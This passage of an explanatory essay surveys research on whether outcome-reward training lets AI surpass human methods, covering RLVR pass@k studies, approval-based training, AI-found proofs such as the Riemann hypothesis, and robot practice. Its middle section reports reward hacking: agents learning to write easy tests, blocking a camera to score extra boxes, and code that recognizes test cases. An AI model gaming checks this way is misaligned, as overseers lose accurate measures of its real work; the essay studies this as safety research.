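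Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large k but dispute the conclusion. A model in training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, its success rate on that problem is probably near one in eight, and pass@256 at that rate is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can make it fail on other problems. By the end of a standard run, the model was solving 64 percent of its training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, so most of its training was on problems it had nearly mastered. On two harder sets of problems, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

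Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. The model can learn from failures alone because their method penalizes every wrong attempt, regardless of how the other attempts scored. Making wrong attempts less likely makes everything else more likely, including solutions the model has hardly tried.

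They also designed a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 was 63.3 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the base model, a difference of three problems out of 30. On three other tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Its single-attempt accuracy was usually somewhat lower than with standard training. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. The results show that outcome training doesn't have to reduce what a model can do, but the evidence that it adds entirely new abilities is weaker.

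*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the distinction may matter less than it seems, because small gains on each step can add up to a large gain on a long solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90 percent a step, it will solve the problem about one time in eight. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without learning any new kind of step. Christiano's argument relies on this mechanism, with outcome reward making the steps reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

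Other researchers have looked inside the models for new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper takes this as evidence that training created them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that outcome training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how it internally represented arithmetic mistakes. Both findings could be right, since a model may develop some new features while its representation of arithmetic mistakes stays the same. Neither finding shows whether a person would recognize the resulting solutions.

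Much of the pass@k evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand problems, whereas R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do, and they suggest that better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might help. Their results are good evidence of how a common recipe behaved on small models, but much weaker evidence that outcome search has a permanent limit.

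### A short horizon in practice

A model that receives feedback on each step can still learn plans that people don't understand. In Farquhar and colleagues' test-writing task, the agent learned to write easy tests even though it received a reward for each step. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers also trained agents with the same rewards but a horizon of one step.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and another language model judged whether its tests were valid and correct. Agents trained with the longer horizon scored higher on the training reward than those trained with a one-step horizon, but lower on a separate set of thorough tests. Both sets of agents sometimes tried writing easy tests to make the coding easier, but only those with the longer horizon learned to rely on this tactic.

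Ignoring future reward improved the agent's real performance in this experiment because the extra reward it gave up came from a trick. But the experiment is little evidence of how capable an agent trained on approval can become. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. The agents were largely recovering a skill they already had. A short horizon also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

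A second experiment let Farquhar and colleagues vary the horizon. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and is supposed to push one of them into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn a point for each. The second box raises the agent's total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves.

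The agent also received approval for each move, which the researchers calculated from a policy that does the job honestly. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer with worse judgment. With larger errors, the agent had to look more than a very short way ahead to do the job at all. Even when the errors were large, an agent with some intermediate horizon did the job well without blocking the camera.

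A longer horizon can make up for poor approval, but it also brings the agent closer to discovering the trick. In the grid, the researchers could find a good horizon by trying each one and watching what happened. Developers of a more capable agent might not know which horizons were safe, because they might not recognize the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained with approval to earn less reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", and probably to miss a Move 37. They still think approval can take an agent beyond imitation and even to superhuman performance, but their experiments don't test this. In the grid, the approval came from a policy that could already do the job, so an agent that followed it perfectly would discover nothing new.

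## What recent systems in mathematics and robotics show

Most of the models in those training experiments were small, and people could already solve the problems. In 2026, much larger systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These successes are harder to interpret because nobody has trained a copy of such a model on human text alone for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to imitate human text and then reward them for outcomes, but they keep much of the method secret. One success can refute the claim that such systems will never solve a certain kind of problem, but it can't show which part of the training was responsible.

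Other developers have said a little more. A talk announcement from Cambridge's pure mathematics department (DPMMS) describes a prover called Aristotle that was trained by reinforcement learning on proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and has since helped solve open problems. The best evidence about the general-purpose models behind the autumn 2026 results is their proofs and mathematicians' assessments of those proofs.

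### Familiar tools in unfamiliar places

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is not unusual for new mathematics.

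Roman Sauer found his own work in two of the solutions. His favorite trick replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of changing systems. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick, and two papers that use it, appear in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Although a person invented the trick, no person had thought of using it on these problems. Sauer adds that mathematicians themselves are often said to have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly.

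Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that people could put to further use once they understood them. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, sees "some tremendous ideas" in papers that he calls atrociously written. He also says the release made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

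Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, it says that a wave can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so it is usually much less concentrated than when it is most focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other conjectures that follow from it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), the key was an auxiliary differential equation. Mathematicians often introduce an extra object to help them study another, so a specialist could recognize this kind of step even though the equation was new.

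The same announcement included a result that requiring approval might have prevented. The exponential time hypothesis concerns the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions holds. Under the hypothesis, the time any program needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers widely believed this, and hundreds of papers assumed it, but an OpenAI system proved it false. An expert who believed the hypothesis would probably have rated early steps toward a refutation poorly, but might have approved every lemma in the finished proof. Approval in advance seems riskier when it is used to choose which directions an agent may explore than when it is used to check whether an argument is sound.

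Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result in the October release used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing to try enormous numbers of proofs on each problem. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by blind search. If outcome search gave the model its ability, most of the searching must have happened during training.

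### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. These zeros determine how far the count of primes up to a number x strays from its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays close to the square root of x.

Many people thought AI could not yet solve the problem. In March 2026, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said mathematicians were fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or that someone would have to connect two areas nobody had connected before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports this and Tao's more recent guess that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. An article in Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, goes further than Tao, saying that language models may be able to solve some of the problems left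 by Paul Erdős, but that the hardest problems need concepts so foreign that they require a new mathematical language, which such models cannot create. Byrnes's argument about frozen imitators supports the same doubt.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where certain functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, meaning that a function can be zero several times over at the same point, and this has no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers.

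Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of what happened next. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. They began to examine chains of theta lifts, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or a million if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

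Specialists know how to perform a theta lift, but the length of the chain was surprising. This resembles Christiano's picture of familiar steps adding up to something no person would have built. But choosing the length was a single insight, and Yudkowsky objected that dividing up work might never produce such insights. Alpöge also had little experience with some of the mathematics Claude used near the end, so he could not have judged every step in advance.

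The rest of the proof is more familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) separates one hard estimate from two well-understood ways of using it. The theta lifts and other tools from modern number theory put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. A standard integral transform shows that a zero to the right of the line would contradict this limit. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there can be none to the left either.

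A rough comparison in Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* suggests that the proof draws on unusually many fields. Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to 12 fields, and the largest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29 percent. The software worked mainly from the names of files and results, so small differences mean little. Zador writes that mathematicians have not so far found a new kind of mathematics in the proof. He compares the proof to the wide and deep search of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

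If that description is right, both parts of Claude's training probably mattered. Imitating the literature of every field would have given it a wider range of tools than any one person has, and outcome reward would have made it better at finding combinations that work. The proof would also fit the second possibility in Tao's remark, a new connection between areas that people had kept apart. Williams cautions that the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. The claim that language models cannot solve the hardest problems was wrong, but we don't yet know whether they can create new concepts.

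The timing also bears on Byrnes's argument. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alpöge's timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the proof on November 16. Claude was therefore building on ideas that were probably too recent for its training data, which is some evidence that a model can extend new work it has read but not been trained on. However, Alpöge carried ideas from one attempt to the next, and Claude had not learned by imitation alone.

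### Correct steps that nobody recognizes

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, rather than as an ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he checked the files. He compiled every one, confirmed that the final theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether each step is valid. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, then checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and results. Every check had succeeded by the day after the announcement.

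People can trust a proof checked in Lean without reading its steps, but someone still has to check what it proves. On the day of the announcement, experts had yet to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), and they soon did.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright, although the Lean version proves everything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

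Alessandro Masullo wrote a rival 940-page proof without AI, using the kind of argument other mathematicians could follow. McBurnett reports that about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it did not prove the theorem. A competent person could have taken most of Masullo's steps, whereas hardly anyone recognizes the steps in Claude's proof, which does prove the theorem.

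Computer-checked proof therefore gives developers a third option besides human methods and unrestricted search. They can let an agent search freely for a proof and accept only what the checker passes. In Lean, a chain of valid steps that ends in the stated theorem always proves it, whereas in the test-writing experiment, steps that were each correct added up to useless code. An agent can still prove the wrong theorem if someone writes the statement incorrectly. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

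But a checker cannot guide an agent to a proof. Lean accepts a valid step whether or not it helps complete the proof, so an agent rewarded for each valid step could write true but pointless equations forever. A mathematician can judge which steps are promising, but may reject a good direction, as with the exponential time hypothesis. The alternative is to reward finished proofs and let the agent discover which steps tend to lead to them. This is outcome search, which Lean makes much safer but does not replace.

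Most work also has no exact statement to check. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This would include a lot of programming and engineering, but not choosing between two transit systems whose effects will take ten years to appear.

Even in mathematics, people disagree about what the outcome should be. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm the subject when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have for new proofs. Tao, who signed the September statement, writes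 in *Math 2.0* (2026) of an "excessive emphasis" on automated problem-solving.

If the goal is understanding, passing a proof checker is an imperfect outcome to reward, and we would expect a system that optimizes hard for it to produce something like 17 million lines that nobody can read. Rewarding steps that people recognize would then have a benefit besides safety, because proofs are more useful to people who can follow them.

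An unreadable proof can also serve as a first draft that is later simplified. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that was more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis that leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. People can now follow much of the argument from that bound to the theorem, but the bound is the hardest part. Search may discover a method before people adopt it, as with the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found.

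### Formalizing proofs that people already had

Two other projects started from human arguments. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles completed the human proof in the 1990s. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Dozens of agents translated the human proof, which fills about 15,000 pages, into Lean in 24 days with directions from Axiom's staff.

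People had worked far more slowly than Axiom's agents, which covered an average of more than 600 pages a day. Georges Gonthier and colleagues took six years to formalize the odd-order theorem, which is only one part of the classification. Its proof is about 250 pages long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gonthier's team, which had to build much of the basic algebra in Coq, an older proof assistant similar to Lean, before it could start on the theorem.

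This is good evidence for dividing up work. A long proof already consists of lemmas with exact statements, so one agent can prove a lemma while another uses it, knowing only its statement. Ought's relay also went best when players could work on self-contained pieces. Lean rejects an invalid line immediately, so errors do not build up as they do in a tree of unchecked answers. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

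The two projects don't show how to divide a problem that nobody has solved, because mathematicians had already spent decades finding the lemmas and the agents' task was to fill in details and repair gaps. The agents might also have done much worse if they had only imitated people. Their developers had trained them partly on outcomes, and a Lean proof is especially convenient to reward because the checker takes little compute and is almost never wrong. The projects' speed shows what many copies of these agents can do with a good plan and a reliable checker, but not that copies of a purely imitative model could do the same.

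The Riemann proof is slight evidence that new arguments can be divided up too. According to McBurnett, within ten days of the announcement Axiom had extended the method to a broader form of the hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems. Once Claude and Alpöge had found the argument, other teams could break it into parts and reuse them.

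### Robots that practice

Robotics companies usually start with behavior cloning because a robot has no proof checker and cannot practice millions of times a day. An operator steers the robot's arms by remote control through a task such as folding a shirt, and a neural network learns to predict the operator's commands from the camera images. The network learns the operator's hesitations along with the skill, and its small errors can build up as they did in the driving example.

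The company Physical Intelligence tried adding practice to cloning in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in images and written instructions and produces movements. The training worked as follows:

1. The robot attempted the task by itself. People recorded whether it succeeded and sometimes took control to correct it.
2. A second network learned to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how much longer the robot would need to succeed.
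3. The developers used these predictions to label each movement as better or worse than expected.
4. The policy learned to reproduce all the recorded movements along with their labels. In use, the robot always asked it for a movement of the better kind.

If the second network predicts that a shirt will take another 40 seconds, then predicts 30 after a one-second movement, the robot is nine seconds ahead of the original prediction, so the movement gets the better label. The reward depends on the result, but the policy still learns by imitation, from a mixture of human demonstrations and its own attempts.

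The robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks a robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Part of the improvement came from the operators' corrections, which are further human demonstrations, rather than from reward.

In these tasks, practice made the robots faster and steadier at work that people had already shown them. This is a large practical gain, and a robot that only copied its operators might never have achieved it, because it would also have copied their pace. But the method mostly selects among movements that an operator or the robot has already made. It can teach a robot to prefer the quickest way it knows to fold a shirt, but the robot would have to come across a very different way during practice before it could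 learn to prefer that one.
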